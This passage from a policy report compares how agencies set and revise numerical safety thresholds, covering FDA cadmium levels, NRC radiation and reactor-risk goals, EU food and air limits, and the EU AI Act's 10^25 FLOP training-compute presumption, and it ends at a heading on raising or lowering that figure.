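
The draft cadmium levels, published on 23 October 2026, follow a similar approach. *What FDA's cadmium and chemical hazard drafts mean for food brands* (Ataman, 2026) lists them as 10 parts per billion for most fruits, vegetables and mixtures, 20 for yogurts and puddings, 25 for carrots and meats, and 45 for dry cereals. Depending on the food, 84% to 100% of the samples FDA tested were already below the proposed level. FDA estimates that the levels could cut cadmium exposure by up to 32% for children who eat a lot of the food in question.

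The cadmium draft also received more outside scrutiny than one would expect from the formal rules for guidance. It went to the White House for review on 22 May 2026, five months before publication. On 2 September, organisations representing growers, food companies and state regulators sent FDA a letter titled *Closer to Zero Cadmium Guidance and the Need for Coordinated Consumer Education* (2026). They supported lower levels of heavy metals but asked FDA to hold the guidance until the agency could launch a consumer education programme alongside it. They could not legally stop the draft, but an agency that needs the industry's cooperation can't easily ignore such a letter.

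Companies have good reasons to treat these levels as limits. Supermarkets don't want to stock baby food above a published federal number, and parents' lawyers can cite it in court. Trigg and Lenz also point out that FDA's levels trigger testing and labelling duties under California law. FDA can therefore change what a binding state law requires by changing its own non-binding guidance. Food companies also have a binding federal duty to identify and control hazards. In the same week as the cadmium levels, FDA issued a draft chapter on how to evaluate lead, arsenic and cadmium under that duty.

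### "Below regulatory concern"

In 1985, while trying to get states to build disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, Congress told the NRC to develop a way to exempt waste with so little radioactivity that it was "below regulatory concern". The NRC responded with a policy statement on 29 August 1986. It invited petitions for exemptions and promised to act quickly on waste that would expose no member of the public to more than a few millirem a year.

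On 3 July 1990 the NRC issued a much broader statement, effective the same day. It covered contaminated land and buildings, consumer products and recycled equipment as well as waste (Federal Register, 1990). The NRC would consider exempting a practice if it gave no individual more than 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem for products that would spread widely among the public. The total dose to everyone exposed could not exceed 1,000 person-rem a year, where one person-rem is one rem received by one person.

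These doses are small next to the 300 millirem a year that the average American receives from nature. But by the ICRP's 1990 estimate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people per rem, someone who received 10 millirem every year for 70 years would have about a one in 2,900 risk of fatal cancer from it. By the same estimate, 1,000 person-rem a year from each exempted practice would cause one death every two years. The NRC could answer that few people would receive the maximum dose for life, but it was still asking the public to accept a much higher risk than the one in a million that a court had refused to let FDA use for lipstick.

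The NRC saw the statement as a framework and planned to take public comments on each exemption that followed. But by then it would already have decided how much risk was too little to regulate. People who objected to radioactive waste in an ordinary landfill therefore had more to gain from attacking the policy than from commenting on one exemption at a time.

The NRC (1993) summarised what happened next in a press release. In February 1991 it responded to public concern by starting consensus talks, and stopped acting on petitions to exempt waste. In July it suspended the whole 1990 policy. The talks ended in December because the NRC could not get all the affected groups to take part, and the agency extended the suspension indefinitely. Congress revoked both policy statements in the Energy Policy Act of October 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew them in August 1993.

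The NRC had effectively abandoned the policy within a year or so, long before Congress acted and without any court ruling against it. An agency can suspend its own policy statement as quickly as it can issue one. EPA's 2024 particle limit was a binding rule, so when the agency's leaders wanted to drop it, they had to ask a court to cancel it, and their request failed.

Congress revoked the statements but not the NRC's power to grant exemptions, so the NRC went back to judging requests one by one. In 1997 it put a numerical limit in a binding rule for one use the 1990 policy had covered, the release of former nuclear sites. An owner can release a site for any use if the remaining contamination will expose people there to no more than 25 millirem a year and is as low as is reasonably achievable.

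That figure is two and a half times the one in the policy statement, and it has lasted nearly thirty years. It must have helped that the rule is narrower and doesn't put radioactive material into consumer products. But the NRC also held public workshops before proposing the rule and then used notice and comment. The contrast suggests that much of the opposition in 1990 was to the exemptions themselves and how the NRC adopted them, more than to the size of the dose.

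### The nuclear safety goals

The dose limits in the last section apply to normal operation. For accidents, the NRC looks at how likely a reactor is to kill people nearby. Since August 1986, a policy statement has set out how much of that risk the agency considers acceptable. The NRC began work on the statement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and tried out a draft for two years before adopting it.

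The statement includes two "quantitative health objectives". For someone living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and 0.1% of that is 5 × 10^-7, or one in two million. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, which gives 2 × 10^-6, or one in 500,000. A goal set as a percentage of a risk should change when that risk changes. Accidents now kill about 6 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first objective would allow slightly more risk than it did in 1986, but people who apply it still generally use the old figure.

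These risks are too small to measure by counting deaths, so engineers estimate them through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a plant could fail, estimate how often each failure would occur, and calculate the radiation dose to people outside. Because the dose is difficult to calculate, the NRC usually uses simpler criteria instead for conventional reactors. One is that core damage should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation.

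The NRC adopted the health objectives to describe how safe plants should be. It has never made them binding on reactor owners, but they affect what it requires. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, NRC staff considered requiring filters on the vents of similar American reactors to catch radioactive material in an accident. In 2015 the commissioners decided against it, partly because the staff had calculated that the cancer risk was already far below the health objective.

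### The Part 53 reactor rule

The NRC came close to making the two health objectives binding. Its existing licensing rules suit reactors cooled by ordinary water, and in 2019 Congress told it to write new ones for any type of reactor. The substitute measures used for conventional plants don't work for every new design. For example, "core damage" has no clear meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already a molten salt. A risk of death means the same thing for every design, so the staff wrote the objectives into the draft of the new rule, known as Part 53, and sent it to the commissioners in March 2023.

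A year later the commissioners refused, in a memo of 4 March 2024 from the Commission's secretary, Carrie Safford. They directed the staff to have each applicant propose its own overall measure of a plant's risk instead and explain how the plant meets it. They wanted the rule's preamble to explain that approving such a measure would not by itself show adequate protection, the legal test for a licence. No single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough" under the older rules either.

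The commissioners also told the staff to make clear that the owner of an operating plant would not have to demonstrate continuously that it met the measure. A plant's calculated risk can change when engineers improve their model, even if nothing at the plant has changed, so a binding number could put the owner in violation. The commissioners left open whether to write some measure into the rule later, once the NRC had experience with new designs. They also rejected the staff's design requirements based on ALARA, more than a year before President Trump directed the NRC by executive order to reconsider ALARA.

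The NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024, received 152 submissions, and summarised the arguments in its replies (NRC, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another commenter argued that applicants could not realistically invent a risk measure and get it approved within a single application when the NRC had taken years to develop its own.

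The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade group, wanted even less in the rule. It suggested leaving the risk measure entirely to guidance, which could allow for differences between designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, had argued in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) that such measures could contribute to a finding of adequate protection but not establish it alone. It called for the NRC and the industry to develop the measures together in workshops. Some commenters had found earlier drafts of the rule too rigid, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

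The NRC took a middle position in its final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), which came out on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. The relevant section, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, contains no figure for risk. An applicant must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives for them that are "acceptable to" the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". The NRC refused to move this requirement into guidance because that would remove a "foundational element" of the rule.

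The rule therefore requires applicants to meet a risk objective but does not specify the number. The NRC said the 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice and that applicants may propose others. Later in 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes approaches its staff would accept. Most applicants will probably choose the 1986 numbers or something derived from them, because arguing for a new measure takes time and the NRC might reject it.

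Both sides had a reasonable case. With a number in the rule, applicants and the public would have known in advance what risk the NRC accepts, and the NRC would have needed notice and comment to relax that number. But estimates of very rare accidents are uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more, and a binding limit of one in two million would imply more precision than the calculation has. The effect of leaving the number out depends largely on what the NRC accepts in practice. If it approves weaker objectives for some designs, outsiders will have to find this out from individual licensing decisions.

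### Why guidance figures last

Thresholds that an agency could change with a notice have lasted as long as those that only Congress could change. FDA's aflatoxin level is 57 years old and the NRC's safety goals are 40, while Congress took 38 years to amend the Delaney Clause for pesticides.

This is partly because nobody can force an agency to reconsider guidance. EPA revised its lead standard after thirty years because a group in Missouri could sue over a missed deadline. FDA has no deadline for reviewing an action level. Anyone may petition FDA to change one, but a court is unlikely to overrule a refusal, and an agency with too few staff will work first on whatever a statute or a judge requires. That may be why the action level for apple juice took ten years.

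Guidance also becomes harder to revise once others rely on it. If grain buyers have written 20 parts per billion into their contracts, or a state legislature has tied labelling duties to FDA's levels, a change affects many people who had no part in the original decision and will want to be heard. The agency then has to consult much as it would for a rule. The White House review of the cadmium draft and the industry's letter are signs of this.

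An old threshold can still be sound. The safety goals state how much risk a nuclear plant may add to the risks people already face, and no discovery about reactors can refute that judgement. New evidence could more easily undermine the aflatoxin level, which depends on how dangerous the toxin is and how well farmers can control it. Flexible enforcement also makes an outdated guidance figure less harmful than an outdated limit in a statute. FDA can act against food below an action level or tolerate food above it, and the European Commission kept similar discretion in its guidelines on AI models.

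That flexibility is a disadvantage for people who rely on the number for protection. FDA's leaders could withdraw the lead levels for baby food tomorrow, and parents would have little chance of getting a court to restore them. They could not withdraw the PCB limit for fish that quickly, because loosening it would require the same hearing procedure as tightening it, which took more than seven years.

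## Limits the European Commission may and may not change: food and air

Baby food sold in the European Union has had a binding cadmium limit since 2015, nearly 12 years before FDA published its draft action levels. The European Commission set that limit in one of its own regulations, and it amends its food limits two or three times a year on average. The Commission cannot change the EU's air pollution limits itself, because that requires the Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

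### Delegated and implementing acts

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in the version that took effect in December 2009, sets the rules on what the Commission may change. Article 290 limits delegated acts to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law itself must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. The Parliament or the Council can veto single acts and, if the law provides for it, revoke the power altogether.

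Article 291 covers implementing acts, which help all member states apply a law in the same way without changing it. A committee of national officials votes on each draft. Under the usual procedure, the Commission can't adopt a draft if a qualified majority votes against it, meaning at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Parliament can object, but its objections aren't binding. The Parliament objected 50 times between 2019 and 2024, according to its *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*.

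Food limits go through an older procedure from 2006 that combines features of both. The committee votes first. If it approves the draft, the Parliament and the Council normally have three months to block it, but only on legal grounds, such as the Commission exceeding its powers. The EU has been phasing this procedure out. In 2019 it converted 64 laws to the newer system, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Delegated and implementing acts* reported, but the Commission still used the old procedure when it rewrote the limits on food contaminants in 2023.

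### What counts as essential

The treaty does not define "essential element". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* of 2012, on border patrols at sea. The EU's border code required guards to prevent illegal crossings but did not specify what they could do to a ship. The Council used the older procedure to add rules that let guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. The Parliament did not veto the rules, but it later sued and won.

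The Court held that the legislature can't delegate provisions that require "political choices falling within the responsibilities" of the legislature. The border rules required such choices because they involved weighing conflicting interests and gave guards new powers that could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. The Court also said that the test for what is essential must rest on objective factors that judges can check, so legislators can't settle the question by calling something non-essential. Part of the border rules was labelled "non-binding guidelines", but the Court found that it bound the patrols in practice, much as the D.C. Circuit had found with FDA's aflatoxin level. Chamon (2013) notes that the ruling matters equally for delegated acts, because Article 290 draws the same line between essential and non-essential elements.

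It is harder to say when a number is essential. Almost any limit involves a conflict of interests, since a stricter one protects some people and burdens others. For example, the Parliament and the Council had capped nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the Commission introduced tests on real roads, where cars polluted far more than in the laboratory, it at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the cap. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that the Commission had altered an essential element of the law.

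The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, and did not rule on the Commission's powers. So the lower court's reasoning is not a binding precedent, though it seems sound, because a multiplier of 2.1 in the test procedure has much the same effect as raising the cap to 168. The case also shows that few people can challenge such a change, since even a city with polluted air cannot.

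### Contaminants in food

The EU's framework law on food contaminants, which the Council adopted in February 1993, prohibits the sale of food with an unacceptable amount of a contaminant and requires producers to keep contaminants as low as they reasonably can. It contains no limits itself but lets the Commission set maximum levels where health requires them. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/915* (2023), which replaced a regulation of 2006, contains the current levels.

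The Commission amended the 2006 regulation more than 40 times in the 16 years it applied. Many of those amendments added a new substance or food, so the Commission revised any one limit less often than the total suggests. The new regulation came into force, and less than two months later the Commission changed its cadmium limits for tiger nuts and some cultivated mushrooms. Two more amendments followed in April 2024, on perchlorate in beans and on deoxynivalenol, a mould toxin found in cereals.

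Deoxynivalenol makes people vomit at high doses and slows growth in animals at lower doses. In September 2017 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, published an opinion that put the tolerable daily intake at 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight and found that many young children were exceeding it. The Commission took until 8 April 2024, longer than it took for some other limits, to reduce the limit for most raw cereals from 1,250 micrograms per kilogram to 1,000. The new limit applied from 1 July 2024.

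| Limit | EFSA opinion | Commission regulation | In effect | Time from opinion to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) in eggs, fish and meat | September 2020 | December 2022 | January 2023 | 2 years 3 months |
| Cadmium in baby food | March 2009 | May 2014 | January 2015 | 5 years 9 months |
| Deoxynivalenol in most raw cereals | September 2017 | April 2024 | July 2024 | 6 years 9 months |

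The Commission spent nearly all of this time on preparation, in which it consults national experts and works out what producers can achieve. The formal procedure can't have added much, since the Parliament and the Council normally have only three months for their part. The deoxynivalenol limit took more than twice as long as EPA's last particle standard, although the Commission had far less need to protect its decision against legal challenge. The PFAS limits show that the Commission can move much faster when it prioritizes a contaminant.

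The Commission can also loosen a limit quickly. In September 2007 it doubled the limit for fumonisins, another group of mould toxins, in raw maize from 2,000 to 4,000 micrograms per kilogram, just before the lower limit was due to apply, because bad weather had made it likely that much of the crop would exceed it. Binding limits are not always strict. The EU's cadmium limit for baby food is 40 parts per billion, whereas FDA's draft levels for most foods are between 10 and 25.

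### Fine particles in outdoor air

The Parliament and the Council set the EU's air pollution limits in Directive 2008/50/EC. Article 28 let the Commission amend technical annexes, such as those on how to measure pollution and where to put monitors. But those amendments could not "have the effect of directly or indirectly modifying" the limits or the dates for meeting them.

The directive's replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe* (2024), repeats this ban almost word for word in Article 24, which lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on much the same technical subjects. The word "indirectly" matters because if the Commission let states move their monitors from busy roads to parks, recorded pollution would fall and a city could meet the limit without cleaning its air. The diesel cities would have had a stronger argument if the car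 emissions law had contained such a clause.

From 1 January 2030, the new directive cuts the annual limit for fine particles (PM2.5) from 25 micrograms per cubic metre to 10, and the limit for nitrogen dioxide from 40 to 20. The World Health Organization (WHO), whose guidelines are not binding, recommended the same limit of 10 for fine particles in 2005, three years before the EU chose 25. The WHO halved its figure to 5 in September 2021.

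The need for legislation only partly explains this delay. The 2008 directive required the Commission to review the particle limit in 2013. It did, but decided not to propose a lower one, partly because many states were still exceeding the existing limits. In December 2019 the Commission announced that it would bring the limits closer to the WHO's. In October 2022 it proposed 10 (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2022)542*, 2022), when the WHO was already recommending 5.

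In September 2023 the Parliament voted for *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe* (2023), amendments that would have added a stricter limit of 5 from 2035. The governments in the Council refused, and the final directive keeps the Commission's figure of 10. States can apply to postpone the deadline, in the hardest cases until 2040. The legislators bargained over when the Commission's limit would apply and what would follow it, but did not change the number. If the Commission could have set the limit by delegated act, it would probably also have chosen 10, perhaps a year or two sooner.

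The European Parliament and Council signed *Directive 2024/2881* (2024) on 23 October 2024, two years after the proposal, and it entered into force on 10 December. The revision became law five years after the 2019 announcement and will bind the member states ten years after it.

The directive also requires the Commission to review the science, a duty that resembles EPA's but is weaker. The first review is due by the end of 2030 and later ones every five years, or sooner if important findings appear, such as new WHO guidelines. The Commission must then report to the Parliament and the Council, but it has to propose new limits only if it "deems it necessary", whereas EPA must make a decision that people can challenge in court. The Commission must also consider costs, which EPA is not allowed to do.

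### How often legislators use the veto

The European Parliament received 1,713 delegated acts between the end of 2009 and mid-2024 and vetoed 16, or just under 1%. It reports a similar rate for the older procedure that applies to food limits, with 19 vetoes among 1,976 measures since 2007. The Council does not use its veto more often. *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) examined the first 545 delegated acts and found six vetoes by the Parliament and two by the Council.

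Kaeding attributes the low numbers mainly to the effort a veto requires. Members of the Parliament usually have at most four months to understand a technical text and win the votes of a majority of all members, not just of those voting. The Commission also dislikes public defeats, so members and governments can often get a draft changed by objecting in private. The veto therefore influences more acts than the count indicates, though nobody can say how many.

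Several of the Parliament's vetoes concerned numbers. In January 2016 it blocked a delegated act on baby food that would have let sugar provide up to 30% of the product's energy, about three times what the WHO recommends. In July 2026 it rejected a timetable for reducing the share of certain crop-based biofuels that counts towards renewable energy targets. The vote was 388 to 248, according to the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution* (2026), and rejection required 361 votes.

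In 2019 the Council vetoed a delegated act on radio systems that let cars warn each other of hazards. It received the act on 13 March, had two months to object, and used its option to take two more (the Council of the EU's *Decision to extend the time-limit for raising objections to a delegated act* (2019)). According to the Council, only seven governments intended to object on 26 June, and many were still undecided. Eight days later the number had risen to 21, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019). The Commission could not reliably tell until the last fortnight whether the Council would veto its act.

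An ordinary EU law took 20 months on average from proposal to signature between 2019 and 2024, or 24 months excluding urgent files that legislators rushed through because of Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The air directive, at two years, was typical. The Parliament's report gives no equivalent average for delegated acts, and one would be hard to calculate because the Commission's preparation often has no official start. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the wait for objections is usually two to four months. The Parliament can shorten this by announcing early that it won't object, which it did for 36 delegated acts in the same five years.

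### Why the legislators kept the air limits

The simplest explanation for why the Commission may change food limits but not air limits is the amount of work. The food regulation contains hundreds of limits, because each contaminant needs a separate limit for each type of food that contains it. The air directive covers about a dozen pollutants. A parliament of 720 members can't sensibly debate every food limit, such as the one for cadmium in tiger nuts, but it can find time to debate fine particles once every decade or two.

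Air limits also burden governments more directly than food limits do. A producer or importer has to withdraw food that exceeds a limit, but when a city's air exceeds one, its government has to write a plan and may have to restrict traffic or pay for cleaner heating. The Commission can take a non-compliant state to the Court of Justice, and under the 2024 directive people whose health has suffered may be able to claim compensation. Governments are unlikely to let the Commission set limits that create such liabilities for them. They have less reason to worry about food limits, and the committee procedure gives them a vote on those.

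Air pollution also attracts far more public attention than most food contaminants. Agence Europe's *EU Council formally adopts revision of directive on "ambient air quality"* (2024) puts the toll at 300,000 deaths, and Balkan Green Energy News' *European Union strengthens air quality standards* cites data showing that 96% of Europeans in cities breathe air more polluted than the WHO's recommended limits. Kaeding mentions a common theory that legislators delegate hard choices to avoid the blame for them. On that theory, they should have been eager to let the Commission set the air limits. They kept that power, which suggests that governments cared more about controlling the cost than about avoiding blame.

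The legal test supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The 2024 directive lists what the EU's institutions should consider when they act on air pollution, including health, jobs, competitiveness, energy poverty and fairness between richer and poorer states. Weighing these against one another closely resembles the political choice that the Court of Justice reserved for the legislature. But setting a limit for deoxynivalenol also involves weighing children's health against farmers' income, and the Commission has done so without difficulty since the 2000s. The number of interests at stake and the size of the cost seem to matter more than whether setting a limit involves a value judgement. Parliament and the Council had room to decide differently in the AI Act, which lets the Commission amend the compute threshold itself.

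## The EU AI Act's training-compute presumption

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, and the Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act that December. Governments and outside experts had been asking for an update since at least the summer of 2025, but by early December 2026 the Commission had not used its power to change the figure. One possible reason is that the threshold has less effect than it seems to.

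### What the presumption does

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the Act's strictest class, models with "systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

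A model's capabilities are hard to measure, and impossible to measure before the model exists, so the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This presumption mainly affects who bears the burden of proof. The provider of a model above the threshold has to show that it doesn't belong in the strict class, while the Commission in practice has to show that a model below the threshold does.

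A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the Commission asks them in its guidelines to estimate the total before the main training run starts. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, for example by submitting benchmark results showing that it trails the most advanced models. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the Act requires safeguards for such models anyway. While the provider waits for an answer, it must meet all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

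The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. This power suits models like DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that came close to the best American models of its time with about a third of the threshold compute. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter for each token (word fragment) of training data. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

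Because of these two routes, an outdated figure does less damage here than in the Delaney Clause. The provider of an ageing AI model can argue that the model is a harmless exception, which the maker of Orange No. 17 could not do for its dye. The argument should get easier every year, because the Commission doesn't read "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that the threshold does not need to be perfect if the Commission can designate models that wrongly fall below it.

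But the exceptions don't fully make up for a badly set threshold. When the Commission judges a rebuttal, it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set too low also weakens the provider's case. Each rebuttal also takes staff time, because the Commission must give reasons for its decision and, before rejecting an argument, must send the provider a draft and hear the reply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

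The Commission itself has to find models with systemic risk that fall below the threshold. Its guidelines currently require notification only from providers whose models cross the compute figure and from those who make large modifications to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. By early December 2026 it appeared not to have published one or announced any designation, so outsiders can't tell how often providers have tried to rebut the presumption, or whether any succeeded.

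### How the Commission can amend the figure

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Article 97 sets out the steps. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states, who advise but, unlike the committee that handles food limits, don't vote. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. After adopting the act, the Commission sends it to the Parliament and the Council, and either can block it within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, or both can end it early by saying they won't object. These steps take about four months, or seven with the extension, plus the time the Commission needs to prepare a draft.

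A veto of a higher figure seems unlikely. The Parliament has blocked just under 1% of delegated acts. In the Council, a veto requires the votes of governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany, which wanted the figure raised, have about a third of the population between them, so nearly every other government would have to vote against the increase. A veto would be more likely if the Commission lowered the figure, since France and Germany would probably oppose the change.

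The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either can revoke the power at any time, but revocation doesn't undo a delegated act already in force. If the Parliament missed its chance to veto a new figure it disliked, revoking the power would leave that figure in force, and only new legislation could then change it.

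### What "when necessary" requires

Article 51(3) says the Commission "shall adopt" the delegated acts, but the words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to the Commission. The Act's preamble is a little firmer, saying that the initial threshold of 10^25 "should be adjusted over time to reflect technological and industrial changes" (text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*). EU courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no duties of its own.

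Someone who wanted to force a revision could argue that the Act makes one necessary when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. They could point out that the Commission expects the level of the "most advanced" models to rise, yet the figure has not changed since 2023. The Commission could answer that the rebuttal procedure already keeps the classification up to date, and that technical changes since 2023 give reasons both to lower the figure and to raise it, so it is not obvious what revision would be necessary.

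A member state, the Parliament or the Council could take the dispute to court, because the EU treaties let them sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case, *Sweden v Commission*, in 2015. A law on pesticides and disinfectants had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it first had to assess the economic impact. The General Court held that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017.

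Sweden's case and the suits over EPA's overdue air quality reviews were fairly simple because the law contained a date. Article 51(3) has no date, so a court would first have to decide that the Commission's judgement about necessity was clearly wrong, and EU judges rarely do that on a technical question. When legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they left Article 51(3) without a date but imposed a stricter duty elsewhere. A new provision on products that other EU laws already cover requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "by 2 August 2027", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

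### What has happened since 2025

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell the member states at a meeting on 18 September about its plan to update the threshold. France, Germany and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the subject separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

The following month, the Commission's research centre published six outside studies on general-purpose models, including the one by Erben and colleagues that recommended 10^26. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that the studies proposed a series of thresholds for systemic risk. They gave the Commission a technical case for a new number, though the opinions in them are the researchers' and not the Commission's.

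In April 2026, while the Commission was still uncommitted, Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable. No draft act or public consultation on a new figure seems to have followed by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, so its staff had other urgent work on the same companies.

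Meanwhile, the legislature changed the Act itself. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 16 June 2026 the Parliament adopted a compromise text it had already agreed with the governments, according to a Council of the EU note. The process was complete on 24 July, just over eight months after the proposal, whereas an ordinary EU law takes about two years. The legislators added two new powers to the list in Article 97 that includes Article 51(3), but they did not change the 10^25 figure.

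The difference is largely due to a deadline. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and many companies and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus postponed these rules, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. Without the delay, a large group of companies would have faced new duties that August. Leaving the compute threshold unchanged had no such immediate effect. More models cross it every few months, but each affects only one provider, which can argue for an exception.

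The Commission may also have had good reasons to wait, though it has not publicly explained the delay. Raising the threshold just as enforcement was starting would have looked like a concession to French and German companies. The Commission would also have been acting before it had seen many notifications, which are its best evidence of what models above the threshold can do.

### The figures in the guidelines

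The Commission has been quicker to revise numbers it can change alone. It took 87 days to raise its draft figure for a general-purpose model to 10^23 FLOP, and it explained the change in a footnote. The draft had relied on several examples of models below 10^23. Universities and non-profit groups had trained these models for research, and the Commission decided they were not typical of what the Act should cover.

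The Commission based the 10^23 FLOP figure on the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough to count as general-purpose models. The figure is the Commission's estimate of the compute usually needed to train such a model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. If developers start training small models on much more or much less data, the figure will need updating even though the preamble stays the same. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology changes.

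Under a second threshold in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The cutoff rises in proportion to the original's training compute, so the Commission will never have to update the fraction merely because models have grown.

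A company that doesn't know the original model's compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback figure instead. Freshfields gives this as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the first as a third of whatever figure Article 51(2) currently contains. If the Commission raised the presumption to 10^26, that fallback would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 without any change to the guidelines. A single delegated act would then relieve both companies that train models and companies that modify them.

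### How many models exceed 10^25

At the end of 2023, when the legislators settled on the figure, four models exceeded it in a widely used database run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. By April 2025, the count had reached about 30, with two models above 10^26. No comparable count seems to have appeared since, but there are forecasts.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, based their forecasts on the total computing power used for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied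 assumptions and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's intervals are much narrower than those of Erben and colleagues, whose highest estimate was 2,007 models by August 2026. Fixing the total compute first probably accounts for part of the difference, because it limits how many large models anyone can train. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their intervals. This is a weak test because they had used the same years to build the method. Their estimate of 23 models for the end of 2024 is somewhat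 better evidence, because Epoch AI counted 24.

The number of models the Commission will have to supervise may differ from these forecasts. Some of the models counted, especially Chinese ones, may never reach the EU market. But the count could also be too low, because the database includes only models notable for their cost, influence or use, and the forecast leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model. When Kumar and Manning wrote, it was also unclear whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines later included those that work from a text prompt.

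The median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, about the same as the 77 forecast to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 now, the number of models above it would therefore return to its present level in about two years.

### Raising or lowering the figure

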